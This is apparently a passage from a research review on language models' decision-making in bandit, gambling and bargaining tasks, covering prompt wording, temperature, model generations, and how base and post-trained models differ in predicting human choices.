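Small changes in the instructions can change a model's choices. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early Gemini models on bandits with three and five arms. One prompt told the model to maximise reward "by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success". The other told it to do so "by finding out which arm" had the highest probability. With the first prompt, the models often settled early on a worse arm. They explored more efficiently with the second, and GPT-4 had the lowest regret.

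Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that the effect of wording differs between models. GPT-4o-mini bluffed on 8% of its low numbers when bluffing was described as part of a story, and on about two-thirds of them when the same game had a formal or minimal description. Claude Haiku's rate was close to 59% with all three descriptions.

The format of the history also affects how well a model performs. Park and colleagues used a sequence in which the better action alternated for a while and then stayed the same. GPT-4 had negative regret when the prompt listed every past loss, but much higher regret than the standard algorithms when the prompt listed only totals, which hide the alternation. In an ordinary bandit, where order carries no information, totals can make the task easier.

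Temperature directly affects how randomly a model chooses when it answers with a single letter. If the model writes out its reasoning first, temperature changes the wording of the steps, but they may still lead to the same conclusion every time, as in Liu and colleagues' trial at a temperature of 0.7. Two studies that use the same temperature can therefore find very different amounts of choice noise.

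Results also depend on which generation of model is tested. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) fitted a decision model to the gambling choices of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Choice noise fell with each generation, and loss aversion shrank until it was negligible. The newer models also chose more consistently than people. Running the same experiment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 could therefore support opposite conclusions about whether language models copy human noise.

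### Base models and their post-trained versions

A base model has had only pre-training, in which it learns to predict text. It shares its pre-training data with its post-trained version, so differences between the two show what the later training did. Shapira and colleagues compared 120 such pairs of open models, using 10,050 decisions that people made in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and two repeated games. They read the probability of each choice directly from the model, without sampling, and correlated it with people's choices.

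The base model predicted people better than its post-trained version in 213 of 235 comparisons. Giving both versions the same prompt format reduced the ratio of base-model wins to losses from about 10 to 1 to about 5 to 1. The post-trained models predicted people better on 2,416 matrix games played only once, in 57 pairs against 14, and on choices between lotteries, in 62 against 28.

The same reversal occurred within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, the post-trained model won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on, the base model won 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training moves predictions towards what people ought to do. This improves predictions in simple one-off games, where people's choices correlated at 0.62 with an equilibrium calculated from the payoffs, but worsens them once people start to retaliate, return favours or react to an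 opponent's record.

Binz and colleagues found that base models predicted people better in every area of psychology they examined, including decision-making. This seems to conflict with the lottery result, but they measured cross-entropy loss, which heavily penalises overconfident predictions, while the lottery study used a correlation, which does not. Their transcripts also include each participant's earlier choices, so most of their predictions are more like predicting later rounds of a game than the first.

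The gap for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen has grown over time, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models kept getting better at predicting people. This suggests that training on text prediction alone brings models closer to human choices, including their noise, and that the later training moves them away.

Even a base model's training text mixes records of choices with advice and textbook answers, so its behaviour doesn't show which of these it learned from. Olmo, one of the model families that Binz and colleagues tested, is fully open, so researchers could search its training text for descriptions of gambles and bandits and check whether these record what people chose or what people should have chosen.
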